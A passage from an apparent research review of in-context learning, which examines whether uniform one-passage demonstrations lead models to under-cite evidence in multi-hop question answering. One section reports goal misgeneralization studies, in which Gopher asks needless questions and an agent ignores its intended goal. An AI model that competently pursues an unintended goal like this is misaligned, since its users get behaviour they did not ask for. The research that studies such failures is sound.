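These results showed that a model could skip steps, but not how often existing models did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, calling it disconnected reasoning. For a question that required two paragraphs, they ran the model once without the first paragraph and once without the second, and kept whichever answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was correct, the model had not needed to combine the paragraphs. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points depended on combining paragraphs. A much simpler, older system got about as many points from combining paragraphs.

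Citing both correct paragraphs earns a model a high evidence score but doesn't prove that it connected them. In the same test, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on inputs that each lacked one of the necessary paragraphs. When they merged its two lists of citations, the result had an evidence F1 of 91.2.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue in response to these findings and compared it with HotpotQA and 2Wiki, which DoubleDipper also uses. A model restricted to one paragraph had an answer F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2Wiki and 32.0 on MuSiQue. In a stricter version of MuSiQue, each question appears twice, once with all its evidence and once with the answer to one step missing from the text. A model earns credit only if it identifies which version it can answer. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on these pairs.

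Correct answers on HotpotQA and 2Wiki are therefore weak evidence that a model used all the passages it needed. MuSiQue is a better dataset for testing whether citing too few passages harms answers. The one-paragraph models had an advantage because they could learn each dataset's quirks from thousands of training questions. A prompted model may not know those quirks, but the graduate students succeeded without such training.

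### Newer benchmarks

*WebDetective*, a benchmark for models that search Wikipedia, tries to close off these routes. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduced it, gives the example "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The question contains no hint of the intended chain of evidence, which goes through his brother, the brother's stepmother and her husband. The researchers hid names in the pages so that a model can learn each name only from the page before it in the chain. They kept a question only if a strong model couldn't answer it from memory, could answer it from the full chain, and failed when any one piece was missing. After human checks, 200 questions remained.

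When the researchers tested 25 models, the share of questions for which a model had enough evidence still differed from the share it answered correctly. GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79% of the questions, counting facts learned in training, but answered only 50.5% correctly. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the figures were 72.5% and 21.5%. GPT-OSS-120B had enough evidence for only 16% of the questions but answered 24% correctly. These models are from 2025, and current ones may be better at using what they find. Counting the right pages can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model will answer.

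*Omanic* (2026) splits each of its 967 four-step test questions into single-step questions with known answers, so a tester can see at which step a model went wrong.

Models probably get more answers wrong when they fail to find passages that the questions need. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions that each draw on one to four paragraphs of a novel. When the models saw only the necessary paragraphs, their average accuracy barely changed with the number of paragraphs, from 94.2% for one to 93.2% for four. The researchers discarded every question that any model got wrong, then put the paragraphs back into 64,000 tokens of the novel. Average accuracy was then 86.4% for one paragraph and 73.8% for four. The models did not cite their evidence, so they may sometimes have found all the paragraphs but failed to combine them.

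### Missing evidence that the model did not need

Elbakian and Carton (2025) compared citations and answers directly in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro four or six demonstrations and asked them to quote evidence from a document before choosing a label, such as whether a scientific abstract supports a claim. They used 300 items from each of five datasets, and also deleted the annotated evidence from each document and asked for the label again.

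When the models missed annotated evidence, they often did not need it. With all of that evidence deleted, GPT-4 still chose the right label in 64% of these cases and Gemini in 67%, across the five datasets combined. Elbakian and Carton conclude that models mostly miss annotated evidence when the document contains other evidence they can use.

That conclusion is a little too strong. With only two or three possible labels, a model can guess correctly, and it may already know some of the answers. More importantly, deleting the evidence had much the same effect on the full samples, where average accuracy was 65% for GPT-4 and 64% for Gemini. Other usable evidence was apparently about as common when the models found the annotated evidence as when they missed it. Many omissions were therefore harmless, but this doesn't show that the models left evidence out because they had found a substitute.

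Missing evidence explained most of GPT-4's wrong labels on HealthFC, a set of medical claims, but not on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In 40 of its 55 errors on HealthFC, GPT-4 had missed evidence and chose the right label once the researchers supplied it. On SciFact, it had found most or all of the annotated evidence in 38 of its 50 errors. Its recall there was almost the same for right and wrong labels, at 0.77 and 0.75, but its precision was 0.84 for right labels and 0.12 for wrong ones. Part of the precision gap is probably due to the scoring, because when an abstract does not address a claim, there is no annotated evidence and anything the model quotes counts as wrong. Still, on SciFact, quoting too much was a better sign of a wrong answer than quoting too little.

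### What a test should record

A test of the one-passage shortcut should record the answer to each question, the number of passages cited, and the precision and recall of those citations. It should report averages separately for questions that need one, two, three or four passages, because one passage is the right number for the first group but too few for the others.

The test should also measure accuracy with a necessary passage removed. The experimenter can replace it with an irrelevant passage of the same length, and should check that no other passage states the same fact. Asking the question with no passages would show whether the model can answer from its training alone.

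Suppose a model answering the question about Graft-De Rijp cites only passage 18 and correctly names Johan Remkes. The experimenter then removes passage 6, which places Graft-De Rijp in North Holland. If the model can no longer answer, it had been using passage 6 without citing it, and only its citations were incomplete. If it still names Remkes, it either had learned the answer in training or picked the only provincial leader in the text.

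The same method could explain Llama's results on MonoRel. The experimenter would remove the statement Llama did not cite. If accuracy stayed near 91%, the cited statement was enough to answer correctly. If accuracy fell towards 50%, Llama had been using both statements but citing only one.

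## Why would a model infer a rule that nobody stated?

Uniform demonstrations can fit a narrow rule better than the intended one. If half of all questions need only one passage, three randomly chosen demonstrations have a one-in-eight chance of all citing one passage under the rule "cite what is needed", but are certain to do so under "cite exactly one passage". A model that uses its prompt as evidence about the task could therefore favour the narrow rule. But the questions in DoubleDipper's demonstrations visibly need only one passage, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from them about which rule applies.

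### Inference about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model uses demonstrations to identify which pattern from its training applies. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the paper as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and revises it as evidence arrives.

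One example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Its training text included many biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. No biography goes from one person's nationality to another person's name, but the model can still recognise the pattern.

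Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. For a finite set of concepts, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As demonstrations accumulate, concepts that predict them badly lose weight exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept eventually outweighs the others if each demonstration separates it from them by more than the error from the unnatural jumps between demonstrations.

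One-passage questions cannot distinguish the two citation rules. The proof also covers such cases, because concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar outputs, so choosing the wrong one adds little error. But this holds only if the real question comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, and a question that needs several passages does not when every demonstration needed only one.

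To test the theory, the researchers trained small models on synthetic text generated from five concepts. The models' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Models trained on only one concept, or prompted with concepts absent from their training, failed to learn from the examples. If the theory is right, a model can infer "cite exactly one passage" only if its training text contained something similar. It probably did, since many texts give one source per claim.

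In some settings, a few demonstrations lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level, and adding more brought it back up. The researchers who observed this suspect that the unfamiliar prompt structure distracted the model. So a drop in scores after three demonstrations doesn't necessarily mean that the model inferred a wrong rule.

These experiments used tiny models, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large, practical ones. Researchers still dispute the account, partly because some models can learn to use nonsense labels that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

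### The size principle

Suppose someone picks a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and gives 2 and 8 as examples. The set could be the fifty even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the examples are drawn at random from the set, the probability of this pair is (1/50)² for the even numbers and (1/6)² for the powers of two, which is about 69 times higher. Each further example that fits both sets multiplies this ratio by about 8.3.

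When examples fit several rules, the examples favour the rule that allows the fewest possibilities, and more strongly with each example. Psychologists call this the size principle. If a rule allows |*h*| possibilities, the probability of drawing *n* particular examples from them at random is (1/|*h*|)^*n*, which falls faster with *n* when |*h*| is larger.

The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked 2 and 8 without regard to the rule and then reported that both belong to the set, the examples would favour neither rule, because that report would be certain under either one.

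Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave this number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They used 255 sets of examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100. They compared its answers with those of several Bayesian models, using a measure of mismatch that runs from 0 to 1. The standard Bayesian model scored 0.56, and removing the size principle gave the worst fit, at 0.65. A version with no prior, which picks the rule that makes the examples most probable, fitted o1-mini's answers best, at 0.42, but fitted people's answers worst.

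A learner of this type has no prior against the rule "cite exactly one passage", so it would adopt the rule after a single demonstration if it ignored what the question needed. But it is unclear how widely the result applies. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B gave less systematic answers than o1-mini, and even 0.42 is a loose fit compared with the 0.30 that the best Bayesian model achieved for people.

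### A worked example

Let rule N be "cite exactly one passage" and rule B be "cite what is needed", and suppose that half of all questions need only one passage. A learner starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of B, since users rarely want incomplete evidence. It then sees *k* demonstrations that each cite one passage. N gives each of these citations a probability of 1 and B gives it a probability of 1/2, so each demonstration doubles the odds for N:

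probability of B = 20 / (20 + 2^*k*)

| One-passage demonstrations | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 2% |

A learner that always follows the more probable rule would still cite every needed passage after four demonstrations, but only one after five. Cattan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, at which a model always writes its most probable next token. If the models worked like this learner, their behaviour would change abruptly.

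The numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. If nine in ten questions needed one passage, each demonstration would multiply the odds for N by only 1.11, and B would still have a probability of 87% after ten demonstrations.

The prior could also favour B less. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports that language models, much like people, are better at learning concepts with a simpler logical form. N is simpler than B because it ignores the question. If the two rules started with even odds, B's probability would fall to 11% after three demonstrations. However, learning simple concepts more easily is not quite the same as preferring the simpler of two rules that both fit the demonstrations.

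An instruction would change only the starting odds, while the effect of the demonstrations keeps growing. If "cite every passage the answer depends on" made B ten times more likely at the start, N would overtake it after eight demonstrations instead of five. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove the broader result that the influence of an instruction's wording generally shrinks at least exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows.

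### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses the probability that a demonstration cites one passage, but it should use that probability given the demonstration's question. For example, one passage is enough to answer the question about the botanical garden in the Graft-De Rijp prompt, so N and B both predict one citation. The demonstration therefore multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2, and the odds stay at 20 to 1 no matter how many such demonstrations there are.

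DoubleDipper's demonstrations resemble examples in the number game that someone picks without regard to the rule. Gemma 2 2B wrote each demonstration question from a single passage, so each question needs only one passage, whichever citation rule the user has in mind.

The shortcut therefore arises when a learner tracks how often the demonstrations cite one passage but not how the number of passages cited depends on the question. A learner might do this because it can't tell how many passages a question needs. In an intermediate case, where each demonstration question seems 80% likely to need only one passage, each demonstration multiplies the odds for N by 1.25, and the probability of B falls to 68% after ten demonstrations.

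A model could also draw a conclusion about the questions instead of the citations. Ten one-passage questions in a row are good evidence that the user mostly asks one-passage questions. That conclusion does no harm if the next question clearly needs two passages, such as a comparison of two bands. But if the need for a second passage is hidden, as in a question about somebody's paternal grandfather, expecting another one-passage question might be enough to make the model stop after the first.

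A single demonstration that cites two passages rules out N, however many one-passage demonstrations come with it. This is the simplest argument for including both kinds of demonstration. A more cautious learner might allow a 5% chance that a demonstration breaks the rule by mistake. If it also ignored the questions, a two-passage demonstration would make N ten times less likely relative to B, which cancels the effect of about three one-passage demonstrations.

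### One, three, five and ten demonstrations

Cattan and colleagues tested all their models except Gemini Pro with one, three, five and ten one-passage demonstrations. The multi-hop columns below give the mean answer F1 across HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give accuracy on Lost, where each question needs one passage.

| Model | Multi-hop, 1 | Multi-hop, 3 | Multi-hop, 5 | Multi-hop, 10 | Lost, 1 | Lost, 10 |
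|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 50.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Gemini Nano | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 27.2 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 9B | 42.6 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.9 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 |

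If one-passage demonstrations gradually taught rule N, and following N harmed answers, multi-hop scores should fall as demonstrations are added, and accuracy on Lost should hold steady or rise. Instead, multi-hop scores were higher with ten demonstrations than with one for six of the seven models, and accuracy on Lost was lower for six. Llama's answer F1 on MuSiQue, the hardest of these datasets to answer from one passage, rose from 25.5 to 34.0. The exception on multi-hop questions was Gemini Flash, whose average fell by less than a point.

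So extra one-passage demonstrations did not generally make multi-hop answers worse, but the models may still have stopped citing enough passages. The researchers published evidence F1 only for three demonstrations, and Llama's results on MonoRel show that answers can improve while the evidence score falls.

The answer scores may also have risen because the answers became shorter. Answer F1 penalises extra words, and the demonstrations all have concise answers. When the prompt asked only for an answer, Gemini Flash scored 10.0 on HotpotQA, although it got 70% of the MonoRel questions right. With three demonstrations, its HotpotQA score was 60.6. Much of that gain probably came from dropping unnecessary words. If the scorer for Lost accepts any answer that contains the expected text, shorter answers might also explain the decline there, because they are less likely to contain it.

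A count of the passages cited after each number of demonstrations, including zero, would be more informative than the published answer scores. A learner that tracks how often the demonstrations cite one passage should cite fewer passages as demonstrations are added. One that adopts the narrowest rule immediately should change its count at the first demonstration and then keep it the same. One that takes account of what each question needs should not change its count. The answer scores can't distinguish the last two learners.

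### Learning the format instead of the task

A model might simply copy the form of the outputs without inferring a rule. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much models use the pairing of inputs with outputs. The study used six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in the other.

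Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. With every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, still kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, though it did noticeably worse on classification.

Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most conditions. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are allowed, what kind of text to expect and how to format the output.

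In DoubleDipper, the allowed output on the evidence line appears to be one number in square brackets, and a model could learn this from a single demonstration. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight demonstrations and suggest that models can learn the format and the set of labels from a few examples. If the one-passage pattern is part of the format, models should therefore learn it from the first few demonstrations, and adding more should change it little.

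Their result also makes the worked example more realistic. B predicts one citation for a one-passage question, but a model that makes little use of how outputs depend on inputs can't count this as evidence for B. It can use only the fact that every demonstration cites one passage.

But not all the models in DoubleDipper treated a single number as the only allowed output. Even Gemma 9B cited more than one passage for some questions. The tasks also differ. A model may know from training that a glowing review is "positive", so it can ignore a wrong label in a demonstration, but it has no similar knowledge of which of twenty passages to cite.

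Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, report that there is still no consensus on whether models learn new pairings of inputs and labels, since later experiments found that some do. They also give an example of a model picking up a shared feature that has nothing to do with the labels. GPT-J had to classify an article about computer games, whose correct label was "technology". The researchers used two sets of demonstrations with the same labels in the same order, each label appearing equally often. GPT-J answered "business" when the demonstration articles mostly had a business flavour and "sports" when they had a sports flavour.

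Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, also found that a single demonstration provides much of the benefit of a full set. On reasoning tasks, models given one randomly chosen demonstration scored at most 7 points lower than those given the usual set, typically seven or eight demonstrations. Accuracy also fell when models were given more "positive" demonstrations, which the researchers attribute to interference and spurious correlations between demonstrations. The drop is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems, because they call a demonstration positive for a question if the model answers correctly when given that demonstration alone. Accuracy with one positive demonstration is therefore 100% by definition, and adding others can only lower it.

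### Which rule do models prefer when two fit?

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models demonstrations that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and each test used 1,200 texts.

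"Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations" compared two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both were much more likely to label text by its sentiment than by features such as length or punctuation. But on tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, Davinci tended to use irrelevant features, such as how many words the sentences shared, while text-davinci-002 tended to do the intended task. The two models also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not fully explain the difference.

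This is mildly reassuring about models trained to follow instructions. B depends on what a question means, while N depends only on the form of the output, so a model with text-davinci-002's biases might be more likely to learn B.

Si and colleagues also tested what happens when some demonstrations contradict the rule a model prefers. They replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fitted only the less natural rule, such as labelling by length. One of these would be enough for an ideal reasoner to reject the preferred rule. But with eight of them, text-davinci-002 followed the less natural rule on only about 52% of the test texts on average, up from 30.5%. Similarly, a two-passage demonstration rules out N in the worked example, but a real model might still follow N for some questions.

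Newer models also benefit from examples that settle the ambiguity. In an illustration from Tong and colleagues, "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could be a list of capitals or of largest cities, so the right answer for the USA is unclear. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" points to largest cities. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The models were more accurate on both tasks tested when the demonstrations pointed to one rule, and this advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations increased from two to eight. This fits the hidden-task account, but the models may have learned less from the ambiguous demonstrations without inferring a wrong rule.

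One-passage demonstrations are ambiguous in a different way. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, sentiment and topic both varied across demonstrations and each predicted the label, whereas the number of citations in DoubleDipper is constant. A preference for sentiment over topic shows which of two varying cues a model follows, but not whether it will treat a constant feature as a requirement.

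## What do other experiments with uniform demonstrations show?

Other experiments confirm that models can copy a feature shared by all their demonstrations, but they do not always copy the number of items. One large model saw only dialogues with two questions, yet it asked one or three when the task required them, and failed only when the task required none. Six smaller models mostly repeated the only label they had seen. In the closest match to the one-passage case, a 2023 experiment, a model saw demonstrations with one answer each and then gave one answer to questions that had several.

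### Ten dialogues with two unknowns

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, on expressions such as x + y − 3. Gopher plays a computer that asks a user for the value of each unknown letter and then evaluates the expression. The prompt contains ten demonstration dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. In one, the user wants the value of q + f. The computer asks for q, then for f, is told they are 1 and 8, and answers 9.

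The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each case. At each turn they measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question ("What's ...") or an answer ("The answer is ..."). It generalised correctly to one and three unknowns. With no unknowns, it generated a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it generated "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it output 8. It also generated "What's 8?" for 9 − 8 and "What's 2?" for −5 + 2.

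Shah and colleagues graph the measured probabilities without giving the numbers. In their summary for DeepMind's website, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), they write that the model "always queries the user at least once".

The instruction at the top of the prompt should have prevented this, because it describes expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and says that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. The ten uniform dialogues apparently influenced the model more than the instruction did.

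### Gopher did not copy the number two

The ten dialogues fit at least three rules, which predict different numbers of questions on new expressions. The last column shows what Gopher typically did.

| Unknowns | Ask about each unknown | Always ask two questions | Ask about each unknown, but at least one question | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
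| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Gopher did not copy the count, since it did not generate a second question about 6 + 2 or stop too early on expressions with three unknowns.

An expression with three unknowns is like a multi-evidence question, because both need more than any demonstration showed. Gopher handled such expressions, which is evidence against the idea that a model always stops at the number it has seen in demonstrations. The rule Gopher seems to have followed would also cause no problems in DoubleDipper, where every question needs at least one passage.

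But the right number of questions is much easier to see in Gopher's task. The unknowns are letters in the expression, and Gopher writes its questions about them one at a time, so it can check after each reply which are left. A model answering the Graft-De Rijp question has to read one passage to find out that it needs another, and it writes all its citations on one line.

The failure with no unknowns is still informative because an ideal reasoner would have had no reason to fail this way. The intended rule also requires two questions when an expression has two unknowns, so the dialogues give no evidence that a question is always necessary. DoubleDipper's demonstrations likewise give no evidence for citing only one passage, but the Gopher result shows that a model may adopt an unsupported rule anyway.

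A simpler possible explanation is that Gopher copied "What's", which begins the computer's first reply in all ten dialogues, and then added a number because the expression contained no letters. A model could similarly copy a single number in square brackets.

The researchers don't report a run with the instruction alone, or one that included some dialogues with no unknowns. As with DoubleDipper, this leaves some doubt about whether the uniform demonstrations caused the failure.

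### Goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which a model could do what its designers intended in a new situation, but competently does something else that worked equally well in training. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data, would make it do the task well. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a model does not need to represent a goal internally or want anything to meet it.

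In their version of a video-game experiment, an agent learned to play levels in which a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in the middle, the agent could still dodge obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

Gopher's intended goal was to evaluate the expression with as little user input as possible, and its unintended goal was to ask a question first. Gopher could still ask questions and do simple arithmetic. If it had produced gibberish when there were no unknowns, the researchers would have called that a capability failure.

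By this definition, the one-passage shortcut would be goal misgeneralization only if the model can find the other passages. Llama on MonoRel is the best candidate, since it must have cited more than one passage for most of those questions when it had only the instruction.

Shah and colleagues designed the Gopher experiment to produce a failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how common these failures are. They suggest taking features that never change in training, varying them in tests, and counting how many cause a failure. In DoubleDipper, such features would include the number of cited passages and the factual form of the questions.

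### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested what happens when all the demonstrations have the same label. The main task is to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". In the uniform condition, all eight demonstrations are labeled "cat" and the test description is of a dog. In the control condition, the labels are balanced. The model is right if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat", so guessing would score about 50%.

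| Model | Accuracy with eight "cat" labels | Accuracy with balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

This effect, which Liu calls fixation, also appeared when three of the models classified sentiment, temperature and size. With four possible labels instead of two, these models scored 0% after demonstrations with uniform labels, 78–92% after balanced labels and 45–73% after random ones. Uniform labels therefore did much more harm than random ones, which fits the earlier finding that random labels usually do little harm.

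Some of the results are less impressive because three of the six models did barely better than guessing in the control, which used balanced labels. Liu reports accuracy of 90–100% without demonstrations for Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B, so even balanced demonstrations seem to have lowered the smallest models' accuracy. Qwen3-8B provides the clearest evidence, because it did well with balanced labels and got nothing right with uniform ones.

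Liu defines the uniform condition by its labels and does not say whether all eight descriptions were of cats. If some were of dogs, their labels were wrong. DoubleDipper's demonstrations are nearly all correct, so they would be less likely to lead a model to ignore the input.

Liu also varied how many of the eight labels were "cat". Qwen3-8B scored 0% when all eight were "cat" and 42% when one was "dog". Liu interprets this as a threshold. The single "dog" label logically rules out "always answer cat", and it helped, but accuracy stayed far below the 86% for balanced labels.

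The position of the counterexample may explain part of this. In another test, one corrective demonstration placed just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration placed first had no effect. If the order varied between runs, the 42% could be an average over all of them, with the counterexample working only when it came late.

### Do nonsense labels refute the inference account?

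In the hidden-task account, a model infers the task from its demonstrations. Liu accepts that the collapse is compatible with this account, because eight "cat" labels are strong evidence for the task "always answer cat". Liu's argument against the account uses nonsense labels. When all eight labels were "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability of more than 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave these five words a combined probability of 42–67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat such a mixture as uninformative and return to the sensible answer, "dog".

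This doesn't follow. The mixture is uninformative about which word goes with which description, but it is strong evidence that the task is not to name the animal. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses. The first is that the task is to name the animal, but any label has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a particular nonsense word by mistake. The second is that each label is one of the five nonsense words, picked at random. The probabilities of the eight labels are:

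name the animal: (1/1000)^8 = 10^−24

pick a nonsense word: (1/5)^8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^−6

The second hypothesis would end up more probable even if the learner had started out a billion times more confident in the first, so the inference account predicts a very low probability for "dog".

Liu's explanation is that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of allowed answers. This fits the results only loosely, since 33–58% of the probability went to words outside the list. A test with four animals is stronger evidence against it. The demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", and the test descriptions were of dogs. Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.345 and was right 44% of the time, and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.409 and was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four animals. Presumably the other labels showed these two models that the task was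 to name an animal. Pythia-1B almost never gave the missing label, and all three models gave "dog" a higher probability when it appeared among the demonstrated labels.

The effect of position is better evidence against a simple inference account, because a learner that treats each demonstration as independent evidence should reach the same conclusion regardless of the order of the demonstrations.

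### Reading the intermediate layers

Liu's second argument against the inference account is based on the models' internal processing. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates the activations, which are lists of numbers that the model keeps for each token. A final step turns the last token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

The first technique, the logit lens, applies that final step to the activations of an earlier layer. The result is a rough indication of what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, Liu found the following:

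1. The readings for uniform and balanced labels begin to differ at layer 3.
2. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" beats "cat" for nearly all the dog descriptions in both conditions.
3. With uniform labels, accuracy then falls from 100% at layer 11 to 0% by layer 14.
4. With balanced labels, it ends at 49%.

Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and later layers override it, and argues that no Bayesian learner would do this. But someone following the rule "always answer cat" would still recognise a dog before saying "cat". The hidden-task account predicts which answers a model gives but not the order of the steps that produce them.

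This measurement also may not show that the middle layers contain the correct answer, because all its test descriptions are of dogs. If the lens favoured the word "dog" at those layers whatever the description was, accuracy would still be near 100%. Liu checked the reverse case, with "dog" labels and cat descriptions, but reports only the final answers. Reading layers 9 to 11 for cat descriptions would settle this. Accuracy also falls by half after layer 11 with balanced labels, so not all of the decline comes from uniformity.

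### Swapping activations

The second technique, activation patching, can show whether particular activations affect the answer. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with balanced labels and save the activations at chosen layers.
2. Run it on a prompt with uniform labels and the same test description.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at those layers with the saved ones.
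4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the one from the balanced prompt.

Liu did this in Pythia-1B, at the last token and at layers 7, 10 and 11. The swap replaced only the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for the balanced prompt. The share of the gap that a swap closes is:

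recovery = (patched − uniform) / (balanced − uniform)

These averages give a recovery of 97%. Liu reports 98.4% (95% confidence interval 84% to 112%), probably because Liu calculated recovery for each test item and then averaged the results.

The choice of layers matters. Liu tried all 560 combinations of three layers. They recovered 18% on average, and the combination of 7, 10 and 11 recovered the second most. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect is spread across more layers, and it took five layers to recover 89%.

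The swap shows that these layers carry enough information about the demonstrations to change the answer, but the demonstrations may also affect it through other parts of the model. When Liu switched off the attention components that seemed to promote the repeated label most, the model still favoured that label. The saved activations also came from a prompt that contained "dog" as a label, so the swap may have worked by supplying that information rather than by removing an override.

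### Chat formatting and two-word labels

All six models in the main experiment are base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Liu also tested two instruction-trained models. With plain text prompts, uniform labels lowered their accuracy by 52 to 87 points compared with balanced ones. With chat formatting, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with uniform labels. Two models are too few to explain the difference, but the near-total collapse in base models is clearly a poor predictor of how a chat assistant will behave. No model in the study has more than 8 billion parameters.

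Most of the labels are single words, but Liu also tried "very positive" and "very negative". Without demonstrations, the models almost never began an answer with "very". After demonstrations with two-word labels, the probability that they did was 0.74 to 0.98. After demonstrations with the single word "positive", it was about 0.0001. When the demonstrations included both two-word labels, the models copied the two-word form, but Liu reports that they still chose correctly between positive and negative.

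This result resembles the one-passage case more closely than the collapse to 0% does, because the models copied the form of the output but still based its content on the input. Similarly, a model that has learned to write one number in brackets could still choose the number of a relevant passage.

### From labels to citations

The number of citations is a different kind of output from a label. In the Graft-De Rijp prompt, the demonstrations cite passages 15, 5 and 17. A model that treated these as the only allowed answers could not cite passages 6 and 18. Gemini Pro could not have reached its average evidence F1 of 86.3 under this restriction.

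The number of citations stays constant in DoubleDipper, but the model never writes that number down. The number depends on whether the model ends the evidence line after the first passage or adds another. To copy it, a model has to learn when to stop, whereas Liu's models only had to prefer a particular word. Nobody seems to have used either of Liu's techniques to look for the one-passage shortcut inside a model.

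Cheng and Zhang (2026) come closer in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, which studies how models represent the form of an output. They gave four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters prompts containing five demonstrations of a simple task, then replaced the activations at the demonstrations' output tokens with activations from a different task. In Llama-3.2-3B, when the demonstrations showed words being repeated, swapping in activations from a capitalization task at layer 8 of 28 made the model write the word in capitals instead in 94% of cases. Replacing the activations at the input tokens or at a single token did not have this effect.

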